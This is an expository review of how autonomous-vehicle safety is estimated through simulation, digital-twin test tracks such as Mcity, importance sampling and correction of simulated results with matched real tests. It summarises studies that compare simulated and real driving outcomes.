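*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of importance sampling for whole trips through traffic. The method builds on earlier work at the University of Michigan, including an experiment in which a learning algorithm chose the dangerous manoeuvres. At each moment, the program looks for the nearby vehicle that poses the greatest danger. For each manoeuvre that vehicle might make, the program multiplies how often human drivers make it by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash. It then makes the vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent and leaves the rest of the traffic unchanged. The program calculates the weight of a trip by dividing the natural probability of what happened at each moment by the probability used in the test, then multiplying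 these ratios together.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same team tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on a simulated copy of the Mcity track. The team estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles from about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours on several cloud computers. It puts the human rate at 3 crashes per million miles, about a thousandth of Autoware's. Importance sampling is hardly needed at Autoware's crash rate, because ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. The experiment shows that the method can be applied to a complete driving system, but it is a weak test of the method's accuracy for a car as safe as a human driver.

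The estimate depends on how often the simulated drivers make mistakes, but recordings of ordinary traffic contain very few serious ones. The Michigan team gives each simulated driver a small chance, at every moment, of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The team adjusts the frequency of each type of mistake until the mix of simulated crashes resembles the mix in real crash records. To make these adjustments, the researchers assume that doubling the frequency of a mistake doubles the number of crashes it causes. This holds only for small changes, so they limit each adjustment to a factor of two and repeat the process. In the resulting traffic, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records.

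The match is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the team had tuned the traffic to crash records. It could also result from two errors that cancel out, because a crash rate is the frequency of dangerous situations multiplied by the share that drivers fail to escape. If simulated drivers made half as many mistakes as real ones but failed to escape the consequences twice as often, the human crash rate would still be correct. A driverless car in this traffic would face only half as many mistakes as on a real road, so its estimated crash rate would be half the true one. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the traffic simulator used in these tests, also states that crash rates are accurate only if the simulated traffic is representative of real driving.

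### Hazards the simulator contains and hazards it omits

The risk on a real road has two parts:

total rate = rate from hazards the simulator contains + rate from hazards it omits.

If a simulator contains cut-ins but not the pedestrians who stumble out from behind parked vans, its miles are evidence about the cut-ins only.

Suppose a developer's cars have driven 200 million real miles without a death from any hazard that the simulation omits. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on the rate of such deaths is 3 per 200 million miles, or 1.5 per 100 million. If the simulation is accurate for the hazards it includes, two billion simulated miles without a death lower the limit for those hazards to 0.15 per 100 million, and 20 billion lower it to 0.015. The limit for the omitted hazards stays at 1.5, which is higher than the human rate of 1.09 for all deaths in RAND's calculation. If the real miles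 were free of deaths of every kind, they alone would limit the total rate to 1.5, and the simulated miles would not lower that limit.

A developer could reasonably use crash records to argue that the real rate is probably much lower than 1.5, the highest the data allow, but the argument covers only hazards that human and driverless cars share. If the records suggest that the simulator contains the causes of 95 percent of road deaths, the remaining causes would account for only about 0.05 deaths per 100 million miles among human drivers. Driverless cars also fail in ways that people don't, and records of human crashes contain no examples of those failures.

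The Michigan test of Autoware shows how much a simulation can leave out. The team bypassed the perception software and gave the car the true position of everything around it, so the estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles excludes crashes that start with the car failing to detect something. The team also limited the tests to daytime, sunny or cloudy weather, and roads with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour.

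Simulation can still reveal failures that nobody expected. On some laps, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck when another car edged into a small roundabout. This happened only when the two cars were in particular relative positions, so a tester writing scenarios by hand would probably have missed it. Liu and colleagues reported the problem to the developers, who fixed it. The simulator could produce this failure because it already contained everything involved: the roundabout, the other car and the planning software.

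### Correcting many simulated tests with a few real ones

Real tests can also correct the simulated results directly. In a *matched test*, the same scenario runs both in simulation and in reality, which shows how wrong the simulator was in that case. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of matched tests to correct a large number of simulated ones. Their estimate of a robot's real performance is

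(average simulated result) + (average of real result minus simulated result in the matched tests).

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 percent of 10,000 simulated runs. In 60 matched tests, it succeeds 48 times in simulation but only 30 times in reality. The real success rate in the matched tests is 30 percentage points lower, so the corrected estimate is 50 percent.

The method, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, removes the simulator's bias however large it is. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the same correction for robot arms, attributes this to the difference term, which is near zero when the simulator is accurate and offsets its error when it isn't. This works only if the matched scenarios are a random sample of the situations the estimate covers. Even then, a poor simulator can make the result less precise.

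Suppose a robot has a 50 percent chance of succeeding in a real trial. The result of one trial then has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the average of n trials has a variance of 0.25/n. A matched test uses the difference between the real and simulated results, which is 0 when they agree and 1 or −1 when they don't. If they disagree in 10 percent of the tests, equally often in each direction, the variance of the difference is 0.10. With plenty of extra simulated runs, 40 matched tests are then as informative as 100 real trials alone. If they disagree in 40 percent of the tests, the variance is 0.40 and it takes 160 matched tests to learn as much as from 100 real trials, so the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

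The solution is to multiply every simulated result in the formula by a weight β, so that a poor simulator has less influence. Setting β = 1 gives the original correction, and β = 0 uses only the real trials. In this example, the best β equals the correlation ρ between real and simulated results, and the variance becomes 0.25 × (1 − ρ²).

| Disagreement | Correlation | Variance without a weight | Variance with the best weight | Matched tests worth 100 real trials, without and with the weight |
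|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 40; 36 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 100; 75 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 160; 96 |

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for a limited number of simulated runs. With n matched tests and k extra simulated runs, the best weight multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ² · k/(k + n).

Simulator errors add less variance when they all go in the same direction than when they go in both. If the simulated robot succeeded in all of the 40 percent of tests where the results differed, the unweighted variance would be 0.24 rather than 0.40. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) makes the general point that the ideal simulator for this correction has a constant error, which need not be small.

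### What the correction saved in practice

Badithela and colleagues tested their method on a real robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph, and added up to about 2,100 objects from an existing collection for the extra simulated runs. Each estimate used 60 matched tests, scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp.

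One policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested how well it handled other objects. Its simulated and real scores had a correlation of about 0.7. With 700 extra simulated objects, the correction narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 and reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25 percent. For the other policy, a general-purpose robot model called π₀, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was more than 20 percent. To get even these correlations, the researchers had to run each simulated test from 20 slightly different starting positions and average the results, because a tiny shift in an object's position can determine whether the robot grasps it.

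These savings are useful but small compared with the number of simulated runs. The researchers also drew repeatedly from their collection to imitate as many as 50,000 extra runs, but the interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000. Beyond that point, the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 matched tests. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) makes the same criticism of importance sampling and bias correction in general: simulated data are plentiful and inexpensive to produce, but they don't add proportionally to what is known about the real robot.

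The choice of extra objects also affects the estimate. π₀ averaged 0.820 on the simulated copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the objects from the collection, so the correction lowers the estimate of its real performance by nearly five points. This correction is right only if the collection is more representative than the 120 real objects of the objects the estimate is supposed to cover.

Luo and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, report a much larger saving for driving. To estimate the average distance to the nearest vehicle, they recreated 138 real drives through intersections in a simulator and added 781 simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the combined data gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives alone. The high correlation is not very surprising, because the simulator had reconstructed the same drives with the same driving policy. When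 the team tested how closely a four-legged robot kept to a commanded speed, the correlation was only 0.07 and the saving was practically zero. A learned formula that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the command raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance still fell by only about 6 percent.

Badithela and colleagues also question the confidence intervals in *Sim2Val*, which rely on a variance estimate that can be too low when there are few matched tests. Their own intervals come with a guarantee for any number of tests. They also compared the two methods, using one simulator setting in place of reality. At 90 percent confidence, both methods gave narrower intervals than the "real" trials alone, but at higher confidence levels only theirs did.

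### When failures are rare

In another experiment, Badithela and colleagues tested π₀ only from easier starting positions, where its average real score was 0.983. The correlation between real and simulated scores fell to −0.05, and the correction did not reduce the number of real trials needed. The real scores had a variance of 0.014, while the differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029.

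This experiment most closely resembles safety testing, because a system that almost always succeeds leaves very little variation for a simulator to explain. If a car fails one test in 1,000, the variance of its real results is about 0.001. A simulator that is wrong in one test in 100 would be excellent by the standards of robotics, but the variance of the difference between simulated and real results would be about 0.01, ten times as large. Weighting the simulated results can prevent this loss of precision, but the tester needs some real failures to choose the weight. Luo and colleagues say their method concerns average performance and may not fully capture safety-critical concerns.

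Chen and Weng's method doesn't need matched tests. Before each real trial, a set of simulators predicts how well the robot will do. The predictions determine how strongly the real result counts as evidence against each possible success rate, and simulators that predict well gain influence. The resulting intervals for the success rate are valid even if every simulator is wrong. In their experiments, the intervals were on average about half as wide as those from the methods they compared it with, and about a third narrower with 30 or fewer real trials.

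However, no method that stays valid with any simulator can give a tighter bound than the 3/n rule after n real trials without a failure. If the true failure rate were slightly below 3/n, a clean run would still occur more than 5 percent of the time, so a method that ruled out that rate would be wrong too often. Matched tests have the same limit. After 300 of them without a disagreement, the simulator could still be wrong in one test in 100, and each of those errors could be a real crash that the simulator missed. A developer would need 275 million matched miles to show with matched tests alone that such crashes kill fewer than 1.09 people per 100 million miles.

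## Test tracks with digital twins

A test track with a digital twin provides the real site and the accurate copy that matched tests need. The best-documented one is Mcity, a 32-acre mock town at the University of Michigan with a downtown, six junctions with traffic lights, three roundabouts, an underpass and a 1,000-foot straight. It opened in 2015 as the first proving ground built specifically for automated cars and connected cars, which exchange radio messages with each other and with roadside equipment.

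Mcity has at least three digital twins. The simulation company rFpro made a commercial one (Autocar Professional, *rFpro creates twin Mcity digital facility for testing connected and automated vehicles*, 2020). Mcity released its own free, open-source twin in December 2024 (Mcity, 2024). The startup Parallel Domain had completed a third by August 2025 (McGuire, *Mcity Profiles in Innovation*, 2026).

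### From the survey to the track

A full round of testing has five steps:

1. *Survey.* Engineers start from a detailed map or drive a car with sensors over the whole site. Parallel Domain worked entirely from logs that the Mcity team had recorded on such drives.
2. *Twin.* They turn the data into a three-dimensional model and connect a traffic simulator to it. Mcity uses TeraSim, and CCAT, a transport research centre that funded some of the work, says the traffic data come from sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit. Since March 2025 Mcity's own twin has also simulated cameras, lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors.
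3. *Virtual runs.* The driving software goes through hundreds or thousands of scenarios in the twin.
4. *Selection.* The testers choose a few of these for the track.
5. *Track runs.* A real car drives the chosen scenarios, and the testers compare the results.

To select test cases, Liu and colleagues took 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and described each by the gap between the two cars and the difference in their speeds. From these they calculated how hard the rear car would have to brake to avoid a crash, and compared that with how hard human drivers had braked. They rated a case high-risk if fewer than one driver in 100 had braked that hard, and left it out if no recorded driver had. This gave 46 cut-ins for the simulator. They had time to run only five cases of each scenario on the track, so they included every risk level at least once.

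For a scenario with one other road user, Mcity can use a dummy car or a dummy child on a robotic platform low enough for the test car to drive over. Dummies become impractical for a whole street of traffic, so Mcity uses virtual vehicles instead. A satellite receiver on the real car reports its position, and the simulator places a copy of the car in the track's digital twin. The virtual vehicles react to the copy. Their positions go back to the real car by radio, and its planning software treats the virtual vehicles as real. The car then physically brakes or swerves on the track to avoid a virtual truck.

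The driving software can run far from the car. In a trial that Mcity describes, a planning program at Purdue University steered a real car among virtual traffic on the track in Michigan, some 250 miles away. The delays were "on the edge of acceptable", but the team used the results to make the car's braking smoother.

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, wants to turn this into a national service. Its Digital Proving Ground is a simulated test environment for showing that automated driving systems are safe. Washabaugh describes the plan in *From Concept to Compliance, MITRE Digital Proving Ground Will Accelerate Validation*. A developer's software drives in the twin of Mcity, the system reports how the software performed, and testers then repeat the tests on the physical track. MITRE (2024) lists crash reconstruction and evidence for exemptions from federal vehicle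 standards among the intended uses. The proving ground is now "a reality", according to MITRE's *Our Capabilities*. Its value as evidence will depend mostly on the physical tests, because a standard report format doesn't make a simulation more accurate.

### What delays and injected objects leave untested

The radio link in the Michigan team's track tests had an average delay of 33 milliseconds, and the simulator updated its traffic every 100 milliseconds. A car at 65 miles an hour travels about one metre during the radio delay and three metres between updates. Unless the software extrapolates, a virtual driver may therefore be reacting to a position nearly four metres behind the real car. This hardly matters when the nearest vehicle is 50 metres away, but it could decide the outcome of a cut-in with a five-metre gap. Some delays may also be much longer than the average. If the link stalled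 for 0.3 seconds, the car would travel almost nine metres in that time.

Sending the virtual vehicles straight to the planning software, as in the simulated Autoware test, skips perception. The result therefore leaves out missed detections and the time a real system needs to recognise objects.

Mcity can also draw the virtual vehicles into the car's camera images, so that the test includes part of perception again. But a virtual truck doesn't reflect the lidar's laser pulses, so it appears in the camera images and not in the lidar data. Software that relies on both might dismiss the truck as a camera error, and a tester would have to simulate the lidar data as well to avoid this. The virtual truck also produces no spray or headlight glare unless someone has programmed these effects.

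In a mixed test, the car's weight, tyres, brakes and steering are real, and so is the road surface. These are hard to simulate well, so a mixed test is most useful for questions such as whether the car can follow the evasive path its planner has chosen.

### The Michigan experiment of 2023

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined a mixed track test with importance sampling so that they could estimate a very low crash rate from a few hundred laps. They trained a neural network to set the probability, at each moment, that the most dangerous nearby vehicle would make a hazardous move.

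Developers usually train such a network with reinforcement learning. The network makes choices in many simulated trips, and the training program makes the choices that led to good results more likely. This works badly when crashes are rare. Suppose a car far behind changes lanes, and twenty seconds later a different car cuts in and causes a crash. The training program gives both manoeuvres some of the credit. The false credit averages out over many crashes, but with only a handful it obscures which manoeuvres caused them.

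*Dense reinforcement learning* removes the moments that don't matter. Ten times a second, the program estimates whether anything the nearby vehicles might do could lead to a crash within about a second. If nothing could, it deletes that moment from the training data and joins the remaining ones together. Each moment then contributes

g = 1[critical] · q̂(s, a) · ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s)

to the adjustment of the network. Here s is the traffic situation, a is the chosen manoeuvre, π(a|s) is the probability the network gave it, and q̂ is an estimate of how well things turned out. The first factor is 1 at a critical moment and 0 otherwise. Feng and colleagues proved that the deletions leave the average adjustment unchanged, because the contributions of uncritical moments average out to zero. Under a simplifying assumption, the variance shrinks at least in proportion to the share of moments kept.

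They first tried this on a simpler task, in which the network was trained to control eight vehicles and make a simulated driverless car crash. The method deleted 99.3 percent of the time steps, and the network learned to cause more crashes. An identical network trained on all the data made no progress.

For the main experiment, the network was trained to make the crash estimate as precise as possible. It was penalized for each crash, and more heavily if the crash had a large weight, meaning that it was much more likely in natural traffic than in the test. Trips without a crash carried no penalty, so the network could improve its score by avoiding crashes that were hard to estimate. When the network generated its own training trips, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. The researchers solved this by generating the trips with a fixed rule that gave the hazardous move a 1 percent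 chance at critical moments.

The team modelled the background traffic on recordings from two large University of Michigan programmes, the Safety Pilot Model Deployment and the Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety System. For any traffic situation, the models gave the probability of each of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. Each virtual driver picked a manoeuvre ten times a second. The hardest braking was 4 metres per second squared, about half of what a car can manage on dry asphalt, so the virtual drivers could not make a full emergency stop.

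On the physical tracks, the researchers drove a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware. They used Mcity and a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility (ACM), also in Michigan. They counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within about 30 percent, and compared this with the number needed in natural traffic:

| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speed-up |
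|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| ACM track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Mcity track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The abstract gives the speed-up as 1,000 to 100,000 times, but the lower figure better reflects what the method achieves in realistic traffic. With the traffic models based on recordings, the track tests would still have taken around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so the researchers used simpler models of how drivers follow other cars and change lanes. That simplification accounts for most of the difference between 2,000 and 160,000.

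The researchers checked the estimated crash rate in simulation, on the 400-metre road. In 234 million trips through natural traffic, a simulated car crashed 1.58 times per ten million trips, or about 37 times in all. In 3.15 million trips through the trained traffic, it crashed about 10,000 times. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed, as did the mix of crash types and the distribution of impact speeds. With only 37 crashes in natural traffic, the check could have missed a 25% error in the estimated rate, but that error would be small compared with the weighting, which reduced the rate by a factor of about 20,000.

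This is good evidence that the weighting works, but both sides of the comparison were simulated. The Lincoln's results could not be checked this way because that would have required driving 25 million laps, so the figures for natural traffic in the last two rows can only be calculated. The Lincoln also received the exact positions of the virtual cars by radio. Its estimated crash rate therefore describes a car with perfect perception in simplified traffic and is not a forecast for Michigan's roads.

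### What followed

A program trained against one driving system may concentrate on situations that another system handles easily. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) therefore extends the method to adapt the traffic to the vehicle under test.

Liu and colleagues then used the method in a two-part test. One part produced the crash-rate estimate for Autoware on the simulated Mcity track. The other, the Driver Licensing Test, is more like a human driving test and has 14 scenarios, chosen to represent 71.5 percent of crashes on comparable roads. A vehicle fails a scenario if it collides in any of that scenario's cases.

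In simulation, Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It stopped for pedestrians at a marked crossing in all 50 cases but hit them in 26 of 33 cases when they crossed elsewhere. In one of these cases, the pedestrian was almost 15 metres ahead at the start, which the researchers class as low-risk. The car braked late and never harder than 2.5 metres per second squared. This points to a fault in the software's decisions, since the simulation had supplied the pedestrian's exact position.

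The team also tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software on the real track, where it faced a dummy car turning left and a dummy child crossing the road. The car used its own sensors and passed all ten cases. This is the more complete test of a car, but ten passes could not rule out a failure rate of one in four, even if the cases had been a random sample.

Liu and colleagues ran the Lincoln for several laps among virtual traffic and saw a variety of crashes, as in the simulation. In the crash they describe, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. They present the track tests as showing that the examination can be run on real cars, and they give no crash rate.

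Later platforms focus on the link between car and simulator. *Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation* (2026) uses low-latency radio to keep a "shadow vehicle" in the simulation aligned with the real car.

### Other centres

At Mcity the car moves through a real place among virtual traffic, while in the University of Warwick's 3xD simulator it sits inside a projected scene. The university says in *Test Environment* that the simulator can reproduce changing light, interference with communications and unexpected events, and can repeat them exactly. A track can't repeat low evening sun exactly. However, the simulator doesn't test how the tyres grip a wet road, and a lidar aimed at a projected pedestrian would measure the distance to the screen. The group that runs the simulator also studies how to combine evidence from virtual and real tests, and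 has a £1.8 million project with Wayve on safety methods for learned driving systems.

Carmakers use similar rooms to study people. Popular Science's *I let GM measure my stress while behind the wheel* (April 2026) describes one at General Motors in which seven projectors surround a mock-up of a car. Sensors record the driver's eye movements, heartbeat and sweating while the car hands back control. GM plans to sell a system in 2028 that lets drivers look away from the road, and neither a driverless test car nor a virtual driver can show whether they will look back in time.

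HORIBA MIRA, a commercial proving ground at Nuneaton in England, opened a £100 million site for connected and autonomous vehicles in 2022. Cumins reports in *Testing new cars on a digital track* that its engineers have made digital twins of every road surface there. The physical site has features that would be tedious to model and easy to get wrong, such as deliberately worn lane markings. Its multistorey car park has two floors with the same layout, one of them open to the sky, so customers can test the same parking manoeuvre in different light. The vehicle maker REE Automotive, a customer at the site, estimates that digital tools can take development 80 percent of the way. This estimate refers to engineering effort, and the remaining 20 percent could contain most of the danger.

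In November 2026, Tongji University in China was running a system at its Jiading campus that controls dozens of traffic participants at once. It is meant to replace pre-programmed dummies with traffic that responds to the car. City News Service's *Tongji University Unveils World's First Cloud-Controlled Autonomous Driving Test System* describes six scenarios, including animals appearing in fog and cars merging in a roundabout. *Multi-Source Human-in-the-Loop Digital Twin Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds real people, who sit in driving simulators and control some of the vehicles around the system under test. These vehicles don't need a model of how humans react, which is a weakness of virtual traffic, though the people driving them know that a crash won't hurt them.

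Robots play a smaller part in this work. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses small wheeled robots only as stand-ins for cars. This makes the tests affordable for a laboratory but leaves out the braking and tyre behaviour of a full-sized vehicle. In Japan, *AI model creation and System Verification of “Telemotion” Infrastructure-Cooperative Autonomous Driving System* (2026) uses a digital twin to check a system that moves cars around factories without drivers. Some robot makers use vehicle tracks, and the American Center for Mobility (2026) lists Motmot and Snowbotix among its users. The centre logged 5,596 test hours in 2025, but its future is uncertain. According to CBS News' *Michigan loaned $35 million to mobility center*, the repayments the state wants would wipe out the centre's annual surplus.

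### What one site shows about other roads

Testing at Mcity teaches testers some things about the car itself, such as how quickly its brakes respond and how closely its simulated lidar matches the real one. If the twin models the brakes and lidar accurately at Mcity, those models should also be accurate on another dry street at similar speeds. Road layout, lane markings and local driving habits vary from place to place, so even a perfect copy of Mcity can't show what they are like at a junction in Phoenix.

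Failures on a test track are more likely than passes to carry over to other roads. If a car brakes too late for a pedestrian at Mcity, it will probably do so on other streets, because nothing about the mock town causes the fault. A pass may depend on details of the site. Cumins describes how a car with lane-keeping assistance can get round a corner in one direction but fail at the same speed in the other, where the markings are worn. A pass at one site therefore can't be assumed to hold in another city.

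Developers act as if driving conditions differ from place to place. The truck company Torc has tested around Dallas for years, and FreightWaves' *Torc Robotics takes autonomous trucks into Michigan’s snow and ice* reports that it is now expanding to Ann Arbor for weather that Dallas lacks. Waymo has human drivers learn the streets of each new city first. Its results on public roads also vary by city. National Law Review's *New Study Finds Waymo Vehicles Crash Far Less Than Human Drivers* reports that Waymo vehicles had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers overall but slightly more in Austin, where the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

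A public twin adds another difficulty, because developers can practise on it. Liu and colleagues vary the traffic on every lap to make their test harder to game, but the roundabouts are always in the same places. A system tuned on the free twin could therefore do better at Mcity than on streets it hasn't seen.

Researchers could measure how well a simulator works at a new site by adjusting it at one site, publishing its predictions for a second, and then driving there. Feng and colleagues had two tracks, but they trained a separate traffic program in each track's digital twin, so their results don't measure this.

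Building twins of many more places would help. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* suggests that a twin of a whole city would be too expensive, citing Mcity's charges of about $2,400 a day for the track and $400 for a vehicle. Those are prices for hiring a test site, so they are a poor guide to the cost of copying streets from drive logs, which Parallel Domain did for Mcity within about seven months of joining as a member. Checking the copy is harder than making it. At Mcity, a tester can send a child-sized dummy into the road and see whether the real car does what the simulated one did, but a city can't close a busy junction every time a tester wants to repeat a near-crash.

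## The same driving tests run in simulation and in reality

Researchers often compare simulated driving with real driving, but they rarely report how often both give the same test result. In 76 percent of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues classified in October 2026, researchers try to reduce the reality gap, for example with better sensor models or more lifelike traffic. In 132 studies, they compare simulation and reality directly or in matched tests. Not all 132 provide evidence about driving tests, because the category includes comparisons of a simulated lidar scan with a real one, which involve no driving.

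The measures fall into four main families. The most common is sensor data or object detection, used in 107 studies, followed by the car's path and speed, used in 96. Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration and steering, are measured in 37 studies, and safety outcomes, such as collisions, in 34. Only eight studies report how often tests pass or fail or how often a human takes over. Only 61 use measures from more than one family, and three use all four.

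One kind of evidence is rarely enough, because a difference between simulation and reality affects a test's result only if it changes what the car does and that change turns a pass into a failure or the reverse. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that each of these steps needs its own evidence. A better renderer might show the reflections on a wet road accurately and score higher for realism, while the car still brakes at exactly the same point.

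A difference that is invisible in the images may matter more than a visible one. Suppose the simulated car detects a pedestrian 0.1 seconds sooner than the real car. At 50 km/h, the real car travels another 1.4 metres before it brakes. If the simulated car stopped one metre short of the pedestrian, the real one hits them. Comparing only images would not reveal this problem, while counting collisions would reveal it but not its cause.

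To judge how far to trust a simulator's results, a tester needs to know what share of simulated passes would fail in reality (false confidence) and what share of simulated failures would pass (false alarms). Lambertenghi and colleagues call for new benchmarks that report both rates. Two experiments from 2020 and 2021 already allow a rough calculation. The driving software they tested is long out of date, so the rates don't apply to current systems, but the experiments show how hard such rates are to measure and interpret.

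### A hesitant pedestrian on a full-size track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software. The tests ran at GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and in a digital twin of it. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and then walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. The car failed if its centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. Its front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so a failure could be a near miss or a collision.

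About 2 percent of 1,294 simulated tests failed. The team chose seven cases for the track and ran them 23 times with a pedestrian dummy:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Pass, with settings close to those of failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Pass, with settings far from those of failures | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Three of the eight runs of simulated failures were therefore false alarms (38 percent), and one of the 15 runs of simulated passes gave false confidence (7 percent). In that run the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

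The 7 percent is very uncertain because it comes from only 15 runs. Even if all the runs were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 28 percent.

A simulation with a low false-confidence rate can also miss most of the dangerous cases when nearly every simulated test passes. About 26 of the 1,294 tests failed. If about 7 percent of the other 1,268 would have failed on the track, the simulation would have missed about 85 dangerous cases, more than three times as many as it flagged. The real number is probably lower, because the one false pass came from a group of tests that the researchers had chosen for being close to failures.

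Some of the disagreement came from variation between track runs rather than from the simulator. One of the two failing cases was unsafe in two track runs and safe in two others, so no single simulated result could have matched all four. In another case the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Part of this variation came from the equipment, since a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

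Fremont and colleagues therefore took four track runs with accurate position data, measured what the dummy had done, and re-simulated each run five times with those values. After allowing for differences in timing, the simulated paths were on average 0.9 to 1.4 metres from the real ones, but only 0.2 to 0.4 metres from each other. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one in every repetition, so repeating the simulation would not have revealed the error. It possibly arose because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope.

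The real tests also took eight people half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day to complete about 25 runs, which is why larger matched experiments often use much smaller cars.

### Scaled cars with distorted camera images

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a car one-sixteenth of full size on an 11-metre indoor track and built a virtual copy of both. The car only had to stay on the road, with no traffic or pedestrians. They tested three neural networks that steer from camera images, each of which could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

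The researchers then distorted the camera images as the car drove, using 19 effects such as blur, fog and changed brightness, each at five strengths. They ran one simulated lap and one real lap for each combination of network, effect and strength, which gave 285 pairs. They also ran 36 pairs with adversarial attacks, which are small image changes calculated to make the network steer the wrong way. The total was 642 laps.

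With distorted images, 25 of the 86 tests that the cars passed in simulation ended in failure on the real track, a false-confidence rate of 29 percent. Judging by the published totals, roughly 18 of the nearly 200 simulated failures, or about 9 percent, were false alarms, meaning that the car passed the same test on the real track. The simulation particularly underestimated failures when brightness, contrast or colour saturation was altered. Under those conditions, the cars completed 18 of 45 laps without a failure in simulation but only 7 on the real track.

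The adversarial attacks had the opposite result. Ten of 32 simulated failures did not occur on the real track, and none of the four simulated passes became a failure there. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real camera images disrupts the attacks, while a simulator's clean images are easier to manipulate. The same simulator can therefore underestimate the risk from one hazard and overestimate it from another, so an average over both would be misleading.

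The researchers trained one version of each network on simulated laps and another on real laps, so different networks drove the simulated and real cars. This makes the figures an unreliable measure of the simulator's error, since some of the 29 percent may come from the difference between the networks. A cleaner experiment would use exactly the same software in both cars, as Fremont and colleagues did.

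The networks chose steering angles with similar distributions in simulation and in reality, but the real car followed a less smooth path and corrected its steering more often. If the researchers had compared only the steering angles, they would have concluded that the simulation transferred well.

They also tried to predict which simulated passes were unreliable. They ran each image through the network several times, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, and used the spread of the steering angles as a measure of uncertainty. If testers repeated only the passes with above-median uncertainty on the real track, they could skip 44 of 86 real tests and save about 13 hours, but they would miss 4 of the 25 real failures. Missing those failures may be acceptable to an engineer looking for bugs, but it is a problem for somebody who has to show that few failures remain.

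### Two simulators and one pedestrian-warning system

Testers who can't afford real runs sometimes check one simulator against another. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) compared two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, by testing PeVi in both. PeVi is a driver-assistance system that warns of pedestrians but doesn't brake. They deliberately kept the scene simple, with a straight road, one car and one pedestrian crossing from the right.

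A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to find dangerous encounters. It produced 400 scenarios in each simulator. The researchers counted a safety violation when the car hit or nearly hit a pedestrian whom PeVi had not detected. They then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other one:

| Simulator that produced the scenarios | Violations found | Still violations in the other simulator |
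|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared, PeVi detected the pedestrian in 45. In the other 106, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close, although the scenarios started the same way. The two programs evidently moved the car or the pedestrian differently, even on an empty straight road. Only a car speed above 72 km/h consistently predicted violations in both programs.

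This experiment can't provide a false-alarm rate, because nobody ran the scenarios with a real car. The 151 disputed violations could be errors in PreScan or real dangers that Pro-SiVIC failed to reproduce. Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator, which is a sensible way to find suspicious results. But two simulators can agree because they share a mistake, so their agreement can't replace a real test.

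Overall agreement can also be high simply because most tests end in a pass. If two simulators each produce failures at random in 5 percent of scenarios, they will still agree on more than 90 percent. In *SimFusion* (2026), which compares simulators with different levels of detail, most of the agreement was on passes, and the simulators agreed on a failure in only 1.7 percent of all scenarios. They disagreed mainly in safety-critical situations.

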